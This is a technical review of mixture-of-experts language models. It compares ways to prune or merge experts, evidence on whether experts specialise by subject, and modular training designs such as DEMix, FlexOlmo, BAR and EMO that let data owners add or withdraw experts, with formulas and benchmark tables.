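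A short finetuning after pruning can matter more than the rule for choosing which experts to remove. Goel and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b, then trained only its attention weights on 2,000 conversations. With this finetuning, the model kept 98.9% of its original performance under the MAESTRO rule and 97.7% under REAP. Without it, the model kept 78.5% and 77.9%. The finetuning added about 20 points, while the two rules differed by about one. Most of the gain was in predicting ordinary text and understanding language, and scores on science and medical questions changed little.

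Storing every expert in fewer bits is an alternative to pruning. Jha found that, at equal memory, the full Qwen3.6 was never worse than the pruned coding model as long as there was room for three bits per weight. Pruning did better only below that, at about 13 GB. For a machine with a little more memory, compressing the whole model is the better choice, and it also keeps the model's abilities in other subjects.

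### Deleting experts or merging them

Merging replaces several experts with one averaged expert, which seems less wasteful than throwing them away. Lasby and colleagues explain why it can do more harm. Take two experts $i$ and $j$, and let $\rho(x) = w_i/(w_i + w_j)$ be expert $i$'s share of their joint weight, which the router sets afresh for each token. A merged expert has one fixed mixture $\alpha$, so, if the merged expert's output is that mixture of the original outputs, its squared error at a token is

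$$(w_i + w_j)^2\,(\rho(x) - \alpha)^2\,\lVert E_i(x) - E_j(x)\rVert^2.$$

If an expert's share of the mixture should be 0.9 for one token and 0.1 for the next, a fixed share of 0.5 is wrong for both. Deleting an expert causes errors only at tokens that would have used it and leaves the other experts unchanged.

In tests on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut to half its size, the coding score fell from 55.8 to 54.1 with REAP, but to 39.7 and 36.4 with two merging methods. On multiple-choice questions, one of the merging methods scored 54.2 and REAP scored 50.3. Averaging experts seems to harm a model's ability to choose among given answers less than its ability to write its own.

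A newer merging method, REAM, avoids adding up the weights of merged experts, so the argument does not apply to it directly. It performs about as well as REAP on academic benchmarks. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared the two methods on five tasks from Hostinger, the web-hosting company where both authors work, with 2,000 requests per task in 17 to 35 languages. These are the scores for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

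| Task | Full model | REAP, 25% removed | REAM, 25% removed | REAP, 50% removed | REAM, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting mentions of colours or fonts | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.1 |
| Extracting brand names | 64.8 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
| Sorting products into categories | 81.7 | 80.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| Describing a web domain | 93.5 | 80.5 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 63.4 |
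| Writing marketing emails | 70.2 | 71.1 | 40.9 | 45.3 | 25.1 |

Across 20 comparisons, which include a second model from Nvidia, REAP was significantly better in 16 and REAM in two, both on brand names. Rasymas and Kvedaras made each pruned or merged model only once and used their own adaptation of REAM's code, so the exact gaps may differ in other tests. The gaps on the two writing tasks are large enough that the same method would probably still do better, at least for models of this kind.

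### Why ordinary models resist being cut

A task's experts are hard to isolate in ordinary mixture-of-experts models because neighbouring tokens use different experts rather than sharing the same few, and a text soon uses most of them. When Jha ran about three million tokens through Qwen3.6, 70% of them from coding material, every expert in every layer received some, so there were no unused experts to delete.

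Load balancing over only a few documents at a time is partly responsible. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to ignore whatever the tokens' vectors have in common. In a small batch, that can include the subject of the text. A later section compares an ordinary model with one balanced over more varied text.

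Pruning can still work because many experts contribute little when they run. *MoE Lens* (2026) finds that some models rely mainly on a small set of experts, while the others add little to the final prediction. But an expert's contribution varies with the input, and a calibration set covers only some inputs.

### Whether experts specialise by subject

Researchers disagree about whether there are subject experts to keep. Dong and colleagues have the most direct evidence that there are. They listed the 128 highest-weighted experts in DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, code and science, and deleted those that appeared on only one list.

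| Experts deleted | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |

Each deletion lowered the score in its own subject by 8 to 12 points and changed scores in the other subjects by at most about two points. The selection was also stable. The lists of important experts for four sets of competition mathematics problems overlapped by more than 84%, and five examples were enough to find over 90% of the important experts for code.

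Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick accept that texts from different fields tend to use different experts, but dispute that this amounts to expertise in a subject. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar experts, whatever made the vectors similar. They found that solutions different models had written to the same competition problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts until the model began its answer. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) likewise describes a "standing committee" of experts that is used for every subject.

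In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two positions. They measured how much each neuron, an individual unit in an expert's hidden layer, contributes to the layer's output for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. In each layer of six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples from the same field shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and samples from different fields shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

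These specialised neurons are unevenly spread across experts that also serve other fields. For each field, between 13% and 23% of experts held a disproportionate number of its specialised neurons, and those experts contained 66% to 83% of the neurons selected for that field alone. The router also sent these experts more tokens from that field than from others. An expert can therefore be partly specialised in medicine while still serving other fields, which would explain why its routing looks specialised in some comparisons and not in others.

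For pruning, the deletion experiment is the stronger evidence because it measures what the model loses rather than which experts process its tokens. The sceptics' results still matter for choosing which experts to keep. On gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single paragraph. The error in predicting prompts rose by less than 10%, but the error in predicting answers rose substantially. A calibration set without answers can therefore miss experts that the model needs. This is consistent with DeepSeek-R1 losing 13 points when Dong and colleagues calibrated on requests alone.

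If specialisation lies in neurons, deleting neurons should do less harm than deleting whole experts, but the results so far are mixed. With a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash removed, the better of two neuron-pruning methods from Zhou and colleagues averaged 71.9 on eleven tasks, compared with 69.0 for REAP, which removes whole experts, and 74.7 for the full model. With half of a Qwen3 model removed, REAP scored 60.8 and the better neuron method 52.7, compared with 78.5 for the full model.

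### How a pruned model fails

A pruned model can do well on the test its developer cares about and much worse on others. Jha's coding version of Qwen3.6, which keeps half the experts, scored 89.6 on one set of programming problems, compared with 89.0 for the full model. On a second set, the score fell from 77.2 to 72.8, and perplexity on general chat worsened from 5.2 to 12.0. The half-size DeepSeek-R1 that Dong and colleagues calibrated on mathematics dropped from 92.7 to 46.4 on medical exam questions, and from 40.5 to 3.5 on tasks that require operating a computer.

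Pruning a model for one language can damage its performance in others, just as pruning for one subject can. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, removed a quarter of the experts from four models using REAP with English calibration text. The median loss in reading comprehension was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, a Qwen3 model kept 93.3% accuracy in English while its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, about chance level. The damaged models invented word forms, switched to English or failed to stop generating text.

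English and Lithuanian calibration kept 90% to 94% of the same experts, so the damage came from the small remainder. In the last layers, 55% to 72% of the expert selections for Lithuanian text go to just eight experts, and English calibration deletes some of them. Calibrating on Lithuanian removed most of the loss and did not significantly harm English comprehension. Other languages may be less affected. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) finds that English calibration remains effective in seven languages under moderate pruning and falls behind only when few experts remain. All seven are widely used, which probably explains much of the difference.

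Long answers give a pruned model more chances to go wrong. In Song and Zheng's tests, 16.0% of the full Qwen3.6's answers to programming problems hit the length limit, compared with 25.8% after RAZOR removed half the experts. On the Hostinger email task, the full Qwen3 model produced 6 runaway answers in 2,000, and the half-size REAP version produced 102. Most of the drop in score on that task came from formatting errors, such as invalid data files or layouts too wide for a phone. The emails that passed the format checks were almost as good as before, averaging 76.5 instead of 79.2, so a test that graded only their content would have missed most of the drop.

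Few pruning studies test safety. Goel and colleagues did, and found that removing half of gpt-oss-20b's experts lowered its safety score only from 58.2 to 56.1. Their tests cover gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgement, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

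## Training one expert for each labelled domain

A developer who controls a model's training can decide in advance which text each expert learns from, whereas pruning relies on finding subject experts in a model that wasn't trained to have them. Training experts this way requires labelled data, in which every document has a tag such as "court opinion" or "medical paper", and documents with the same tag form a domain. The tag usually records only the document's source, because that is known without reading it.

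Domain labels determine which data trains each expert, but all the experts also rely on shared weights, mainly attention. If training on medical papers also updates those shared weights, deleting the medical expert removes only part of what the model learned from the papers. The designs below differ mostly in how they treat the shared weights.

### Early designs, 2021 to 2024

*DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced every feed-forward network in a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of training text. The sources included court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. During training, the source label alone determined the expert, without a learned router, so every token of a court opinion went to the legal expert in every layer. The attention layers and the embedding table, which turns each token into its first vector, were trained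 on all eight sources.

New text often has no label, so when the model is in use it estimates one. With $x$ for the text so far and $D$ for its domain, the weight of expert $j$ is

$$p(D=j \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid D=j)\,p(D=j)}{\sum_{j'} p(x \mid D=j')\,p(D=j')}.$$

Here $p(x \mid D=j)$ is the probability the model assigns to the text when it uses expert $j$, and $p(D=j)$ is a prior estimate of how common the domain is. Suppose only the medical and news domains are plausible, both are equally common, and the text is four times as probable under the medical expert. The medical expert then gets a weight of 0.8 and the news expert 0.2. In the largest DEMix model, this mixing gave an average perplexity of 17.0 on eight sources absent from training, compared with 21.1 for the best single expert. An ordinary model trained on the same balanced data reached 17.1, so the modular model generalised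 about as well as the ordinary one.

Adding a domain takes little compute. Gururangan and colleagues copied the expert closest to the new domain and trained only the copy, for at most an hour on eight GPUs. Eight experts added this way lowered perplexity on the new sources from 17.0 to 12.5. This training could not overwrite what the model had learned about its old domains, because it changed none of the existing weights.

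Removal is less complete. The table gives perplexities for a small DEMix model, and the last column comes from a model trained from scratch without the source.

| Text | With its expert | Expert removed | Never trained on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

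Training on medical papers improved perplexity on them by 9.5 points, and 3.3 points of that improvement remained after the medical expert was removed, probably because the shared weights had also learned from the papers. For web pages, removing the expert made perplexity worse than if the model had never trained on them. Gururangan and colleagues state that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain, because the domains share attention and embedding weights.

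In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) removed the shared parameters. They trained one seed model on mixed text, copied it once per domain and trained each copy separately, attention included. Each copy is a complete language model, and the copies' predictions are averaged with weights like those in the formula above. At the largest size, this set reached a perplexity of 13.0 on its training domains, compared with 13.7 for DEMix and 14.2 for an ordinary model. Specialisation by domain was essential, as a set of medium-sized models trained on random portions of the same data reached only 17.4, compared with 13.4 for a set trained by domain.

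Dropping one of these models removes everything that it alone learned, but the other copies keep what they inherited from the seed model. When Li and colleagues trained the seed on all eight domains, removing a domain's model raised perplexity on that domain by 9.4 on average. With a seed trained only on Wikipedia, the rise was 11.9, but the complete set had slightly worse perplexity, at 17.7 instead of 17.2. Even with the Wikipedia seed, forgetting is guaranteed only if the data is also missing from the other domains, and web text can easily contain copies of a news article.

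Separate models are awkward to use, since each has its own attention and a developer cannot finetune them as one model. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, therefore merged separately trained models into one MoE model. They started from Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, and trained three copies, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original became four experts in each layer. They averaged the four models' weights for attention and everything else. They then added a router and trained the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

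The merged model averaged 47.9 on the benchmarks, compared with 43.4 for Branch-Train-Merge and 44.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Freezing the experts during the joint training barely changed the average. The experts had evidently learned their subjects already, and the joint training mainly repaired the averaged attention layers and trained the router. But joint training requires someone to hold all the data in one place, and lets data from every domain change the shared weights.

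### How FlexOlmo keeps the data apart

A hospital or newspaper may be willing to contribute to a model but not to hand over its archive. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a method for such owners, who train their own experts and can take them back later. It has four steps:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text and gives each data owner a copy.
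2. Each owner turns the copy into an MoE model with two experts per layer. Both start with the weights of the public feed-forward network.
3. The owner trains one of the two experts on 50 billion tokens of private data, together with the part of the router that belongs to it. The other expert, attention and all remaining weights stay frozen.
4. The owner returns the trained expert, and the developer places it beside the public expert and those of the other owners.

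The frozen public model keeps the owners' experts compatible, although no owner sees another's expert. Every expert receives vectors from the same attention layers and learns to work alongside the same public expert. In a smaller experiment with four experts, the full recipe averaged 46.7, compared with 38.8 without this coordinated training.

The finished model has eight experts per layer and uses four per token, so 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters are active. The four unused experts account for the 17-billion difference, so each expert has about 4.25 billion parameters and the rest of the model has about 3 billion. These experts are far coarser than EMO's. Leaving one out saves about 8.5 GB at two bytes per parameter, but each token uses nearly three times as many parameters as in the original 7-billion-parameter model.

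### Building a router that nobody trained on all the data

A normal router learns from all the data at once, which is exactly what FlexOlmo has to avoid. The method relies on the fact that a router's matrix has one row per expert. The score of expert $i$ for a token's vector $x$ is the product $r_i \cdot x$, so each owner can produce one row and the developer can stack them:

$$W_r = \begin{bmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix}, \qquad r_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{d \in S_i} \mathbf{E}(d).$$

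The arrow gives the row's starting value. To compute it, the owner embeds a sample $S_i$ of 1,000 documents with an existing embedding model $\mathbf{E}$ and averages the vectors. Training then adjusts the row while the public row $r_{\text{pub}}$ stays fixed. Rows that started from random values ended up very similar to one another, which made it hard for the merged router to distinguish the experts.

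One difficulty remains, because each row has learned only to compete with the public row. The mathematics row has never competed with the news row, and both may score well on text that suits neither. Shi and colleagues add a negative bias $b_i$ to each owner's expert, which then beats the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x.$$

For example, suppose a model uses two experts per token and the scores are 2.3 for mathematics, 2.1 for news and 2.0 for the public expert. Without a bias, the router picks mathematics and news. A bias of −0.2 lowers the two private experts' scores to 2.1 and 1.9, so the public expert replaces the news expert, whose lead was too small to be very meaningful. In the four-expert experiment, the bias raised the average from 45.8 to 46.7.

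The developer can also tune the finished router on public text. Each owner trains a small classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developer then trains the router rows on those documents and on general public text. The private data still stays with its owner.

### What the combined model gains

Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational material, mathematics and Reddit. The table gives some of the reported scores. Each single-domain row shows a separate model that was trained further on that domain alone.

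| Model | Mathematics | Code | News writing | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 55.9 | 42.4 |
| Mathematics only | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| Code only | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| News only | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, two models active | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 | 58.8 | 51.3 |
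| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 60.4 | 52.4 |

The single-domain models lose much of what the public model had learned, but the combined model mostly avoids this loss. The combined model performs nearly as well as the mathematics specialist at mathematics and better than the news specialist at news writing.

In the four-expert experiment, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 with a tuned router, while an ordinary MoE model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computation, averaged 51.5. When Shi and colleagues limited the ordinary model to the same computation as FlexOlmo, it saw only half the data and scored 46.3. An organisation that can legally pool its data and has the computing power for the extra training would therefore get a better model by pooling it.

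They also applied the method to a stronger public model, adding one expert for mathematics and one for code. The expanded model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the standard version given the same amount of extra training. The expanded model needs about 2.5 times as much computation to run.

### What happens when an owner withdraws

An owner can withdraw by having the developer delete one expert and one row of the router, without any retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model's score on news writing fell, but its other scores hardly changed. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of Ai2, the non-profit institute behind most of this work, said that an owner could leave "without any major damage at inference time" (Ai2, 2025).

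Shi and colleagues also say that removing the module guarantees complete removal of its data. This is true of the basic version, because the private data changed only the expert and its row, so deleting both leaves only weights that the data never affected. DEMix has no such guarantee, because its attention weights were trained on every domain.

Router tuning weakens the guarantee slightly. The developer tuned every row, including those that remain after the news expert is removed, on public documents, some of which the news owner's classifier chose. The influence is indirect and probably tiny, but an owner who wants a strict guarantee should ask for either the untuned router, which scores about one point lower on average, or a new round of tuning without the documents chosen for the withdrawn expert.

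The guarantee is also limited to a dataset, so removing that data may leave the model able to write about the same subject. Without a news expert, the public model scored 76.0 on news writing, and the full model scores only 80.7. The guarantee is enough for a newspaper that wants to withdraw its articles. A developer who wants the model to be unable to write about a subject would also have to keep that subject out of the public data and every other expert.

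An owner also cannot recall copies of an expert that others have already downloaded, which matters if someone can extract the training text from it. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a document, generated ten continuations, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematics data, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% for a public model that was not trained on the data. They suggest that owners of sensitive data use differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one document can affect the weights.

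### Smaller experts

An expert with 4.25 billion parameters is a large addition for one dataset. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, compressed the FlexOlmo experts by storing only how each differs from the public one. For a weight matrix $W_i$ in an expert and the matching public matrix $W_0$, they compute the difference and approximate it by a product of two thin matrices:

$$W_i - W_0 \approx B_i A_i,$$

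where $B_i$ has $r$ columns and $A_i$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$, called the rank, sets how much detail survives. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, the two thin matrices together have about 0.5 million, or 3%. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the best approximation for any given rank, so the compression needs no training.

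Choosing a suitable rank for each of six experts reduced the model from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion and raised its average score from 45.46 to 47.18. The code and Reddit experts did best at rank 512 and the creative writing expert at rank 16, while the mathematics and academic paper experts needed rank 2,048. Benchmarks that depend on reasoning generally needed higher ranks than those that depend on knowledge.

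It would be surprising if discarding detail improved the model. Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks using scores on the same benchmarks, which favours the compressed version. Their average also leaves out the specialised mathematics and code tests on which FlexOlmo's experts helped most, and only the mathematics expert got worse when compressed. The memory saving is much more certain than the quality gain. Compressed experts can still be withdrawn, because each is defined relative to the frozen public model and depends on no other owner's data.

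### Extending the method to post-training

FlexOlmo covers only pretraining. Morrison and colleagues extended the approach to post-training with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), which they used to build the model with a separate safety expert mentioned earlier. They began with an already post-trained 7-billion-parameter chat model and added four experts, for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. As in FlexOlmo, each expert trains in a two-expert model beside a frozen anchor, which here preserves the chat model's feed-forward networks. The new expert starts from the model as it was before post-training, so that it does not have to unlearn behaviour learned in post-training.

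Because post-training also has to change the shared weights, BAR makes them trainable in stages.

| Stage | Experts that go through it | Shared weights that train |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training, 50 billion tokens | Mathematics, code | None |
| Supervised finetuning | All four | Embeddings and the output layer |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code | All, including attention |

The output layer turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token. Both this layer and the embeddings have to change during finetuning because some skills use new tokens, such as the markers around a call to an outside tool. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 on tool use when these weights were trainable but 20.3 when they were frozen, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model without tool-use training. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the reward stayed flat when the shared weights were frozen,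 so the model was learning almost nothing.

Finetuning an expert only on its own subject lowers the model's performance on other subjects, even though the anchor is frozen. A mathematics expert finetuned only on mathematics averaged 25.8 across all subjects, below the original chat model's 31.3. Mixing in general instruction data raised the average to 36.8 and also improved the mathematics score.

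After this training, there are four two-expert models whose shared weights no longer match. Morrison and colleagues merge them by averaging. If $\theta$ stands for the original shared weights and $\Delta_i$ for the change they underwent while expert $i$ was training, the merged model with $k$ new experts uses

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i.$$

They then freeze everything except the router and train it on 5% of the finetuning data, sampled from all the domains.

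Averaging weights can ruin a model. When Morrison and colleagues trained ordinary models separately, with mid-training included, and averaged all their weights, the resulting model scored 6.5 overall and could barely produce an answer. BAR probably avoids this problem because its shared weights stay frozen during mid-training, when weights change the most. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 1,500 times higher in mid-training than in reinforcement learning.

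### How BAR compares with retraining

The overall score in this table is the average of seven categories, which also include knowledge, reasoning and safety.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 |
| BAR, all five experts | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
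| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 |

BAR beats retraining on only the finetuning and reinforcement-learning data, and comes within 1.4 points of retraining that also includes mid-training. Retraining with mid-training has its largest advantage over BAR in code, at nearly ten points, but it requires all the data and the original model from before mid-training, which outside developers seldom have.

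BAR looks better in this comparison than it would in use. It runs all five of its experts for every token, while the retrained models are ordinary 7-billion-parameter models. If its experts are the size of FlexOlmo's, as the matching base design suggests, BAR uses about 24 billion active parameters, more than three times as many. Its chat score also fell by ten points, about twice as much as with retraining, although the method is supposed to preserve the original model's general abilities. On one of the two chat tests, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions, the score dropped from 77.8 to 66.0.

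Running fewer experts would take less compute, but BAR's performance suffers if the number is cut by more than a little. Morrison and colleagues trained and tested the router with different numbers of active experts.

| Active experts | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 42.2 |
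| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 44.5 |
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 31.6 |

With three active experts, the model is worse at mathematics than the chat model it came from. The knowledge is still there, because the mathematics expert and the anchor alone scored 55.8 before merging. A router that picked those two for every mathematics question might do nearly as well as the full model, so poor routing is a likely cause of the drop. Morrison and colleagues call for better routing and suggest splitting each expert into smaller ones.

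The savings discussed earlier depend on how varied the requests are. An operator who knows that all requests concern mathematics could load only the anchor and the mathematics expert, without needing the router to select them. A general service has to keep at least four of the five running.

### The cost of adding and replacing domains

Modular training saves most when domains arrive one at a time. Suppose that training on one domain costs one unit. Retraining has to process every earlier domain again whenever a new one arrives, so after $n$ additions it has cost

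$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

BAR trains only the new expert when a domain is added, plus a short round of router training. If training on one domain counts as one unit, adding $n$ domains one at a time takes $n$ units, excluding router training. Retraining on all the domains at each addition takes $n(n+1)/2$ units, which grows quadratically rather than linearly. After four domains, BAR has used 4 units and full retraining 10, and after ten domains the totals are 10 and 55.

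The comparison assumes that a unit takes the same amount of computation in both cases, but training a model with two experts takes more than training an ordinary one. If it takes $c$ times as much, BAR needs less computation overall once $(n+1)/2$ exceeds $c$. Even if $c = 2$, this happens from the fourth domain onwards. If all the domains are available at the start, however, retraining processes each of them once and takes only $n$ units, so BAR has no such advantage.

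An expert can also be replaced after the model is built. Morrison and colleagues replaced a code expert trained on older data with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The code score rose by 16.5 points, from 33.4 to 49.9, while chat rose by 1.9 points and no other category changed by more than 0.5. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points and changed the other categories by at most 1.1. A team can therefore improve one subject without having to agree on a new data mixture with every other team.

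The savings last only as long as the developer keeps the same anchor. Each expert is trained to work with that particular frozen model, so switching to a better one currently means retraining every expert. Because base models improve quickly, developers may have to rebuild a collection of experts before it is large enough to justify the effort.

### Clean removal and the shared weights

The averaging formula also explains why it is harder to withdraw an expert from BAR than from FlexOlmo. In FlexOlmo every $\Delta_i$ is zero, because the shared weights never change. In BAR, switching off the code expert leaves $\tfrac{1}{4}\Delta_{\text{code}}$ in the embeddings, the output layer and attention, and the router was also trained on code data. These traces may be small, given the low learning rate, and general changes to attention are unlikely to store many facts. But Morrison and colleagues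 did not measure what the traces contain, so an operator cannot promise that a switched-off expert's data has no further effect.

A developer who has kept the separate two-expert models can still remove an expert properly. The developer averages the shared weights again without the code expert's version,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i \neq \text{code}}\Delta_i,$$

and trains a new router on data from the remaining domains. None of the resulting weights have learned from the code expert's data. Since each expert trained independently, the others need no changes.

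Morrison and colleagues added experts one by one, and their results suggest how such a model would perform. With experts for mathematics and code but not yet for tool use, the model scored 19.9 on tool use. Adding the tool-use expert raised this to 45.8, while the mathematics score fell from 58.5 to 56.5, so leaving that expert out does not reduce mathematics performance.

| Method | Weights outside the module that its data changes | What a clean removal requires |
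|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Attention and embeddings | Training again from scratch |
| Branch-Train-Merge | None, if the seed data excluded the domain | Dropping one model |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Attention, the router and the other experts | A new merge and new joint training |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | None | Deleting one expert and one router row |
| BAR | Embeddings, output layer, attention and router | A new average and new router training |

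If an owner withdraws once, recomputing the average and briefly training the router takes little compute. Doing so is less practical for a service that switches experts on and off for each user. Four optional experts allow 16 configurations, and under BAR each would need its own router and its own version of roughly 3 billion shared weights, about 6 GB. FlexOlmo can use one set of shared weights for all 16, but in Morrison and colleagues' tests, freezing those weights kept the experts from learning tool use or improving through reinforcement learning.

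## Letting groups of experts form from document boundaries

These designs depend on domain labels, which take a lot of work to produce for a large web corpus and are often ambiguous. A page about hospital software, for example, could count as medicine, business or code. A fixed list of domains also provides no basis for choosing which experts to load for a task that fits none of them.

EMO, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, forms groups of experts without subject labels. It relies on the tokens in a document usually being about the same subject. During training, the router picks a limited pool of experts for each document and sends each of the document's tokens only to experts in that pool. Documents on similar subjects tend to get similar pools, so groups of experts form for those subjects.

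### How a document gets its pool

For a training document of $T$ tokens, each MoE layer goes through four steps:

1. The router computes a probability $p_t(i)$ for every token $t$ and every routed expert $i$, as in an ordinary model.
2. The layer averages these probabilities over the document. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool $D$.
3. For each token, the layer sets the probabilities outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one.
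4. Each token uses the $k$ experts with the highest rescaled probabilities, plus the shared expert.

In symbols, the average and the rescaled probabilities are

$$\bar p(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(i), \qquad \hat p_t(i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in D} p_t(j)} & \text{if } i \in D,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and $\hat p_t(i)$ is also the weight on expert $i$'s output.

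Take a layer with six routed experts, $d=3$ and $k=2$, and a document that consists of four tokens.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| patient | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| needs | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| insulin | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
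| Average | 0.293 | 0.213 | 0.063 | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.075 |

Experts 1, 2 and 5 have the highest averages and form the pool. In an ordinary model, "The" would use experts 4 and 2. Expert 4 is outside the pool, so the layer rescales the weights of experts 1, 2 and 5 from 0.12, 0.20 and 0.08 to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and "The" uses experts 2 and 1 instead. "Insulin" still uses experts 1 and 5, but their weights rise from 0.45 and 0.30 to 0.53 and 0.35.

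Expert 4 looks like a specialist in words such as "the". Because the pool excludes it, experts 1 and 2 are trained to handle "the" in medical text. Over many documents, this should enable the medical group to work without the other experts, so that an operator can load it alone.

The averages include words that come later in the document, so a layer can compute them only in training, when the whole text is available. When the model is in use, the operator either leaves all the experts available or fixes a subset in advance.

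### Balancing over many documents

The load-balancing loss $N\sum_i f_i P_i$ works against modularity when it covers only a few documents. Suppose a processor computes it over a single document, and the router spreads that document's tokens evenly over a pool of 32 of the 127 routed experts, giving the others no probability. Then $f_i$ and $P_i$ are both 1/32 for those 32 experts, and the loss is $127 \times 32 \times (1/32)^2 \approx 4.0$. Spreading the tokens evenly over all 127 experts would lower it to 1, so training pushes them out of the pool.

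Wang and colleagues therefore compute $f_i$ over the documents on all processors together, while $P_i$ still comes from the documents on one processor. If different documents use different pools and all the experts are equally busy overall, every $f_i$ is 1/127 and the loss on each processor is

$$127\sum_i \tfrac{1}{127}\,P_i = \sum_i P_i = 1,$$

whichever pool its own documents use. The penalty then no longer discourages a document from keeping to a few experts. With the local version, the size of the weight updates spiked repeatedly during the first 3,000 steps of training. The global version removed most of the spikes.

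The technique comes from *Demons in the Detail* (2025), which compared the two kinds of balancing in ordinary MoE models. Global balancing gave better scores, and the router assigned more probability to its chosen experts, especially in domains that already used certain experts more than others. Training was somewhat slower because work was spread less evenly across experts at any one moment. Adding back a local penalty at 1% of the global weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, with very little loss in quality.

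Global balancing alone doesn't make subsets of experts usable, though. The ordinary model that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison seems to use it too, and that model still breaks down when they remove experts.

### Varying the size of the pool

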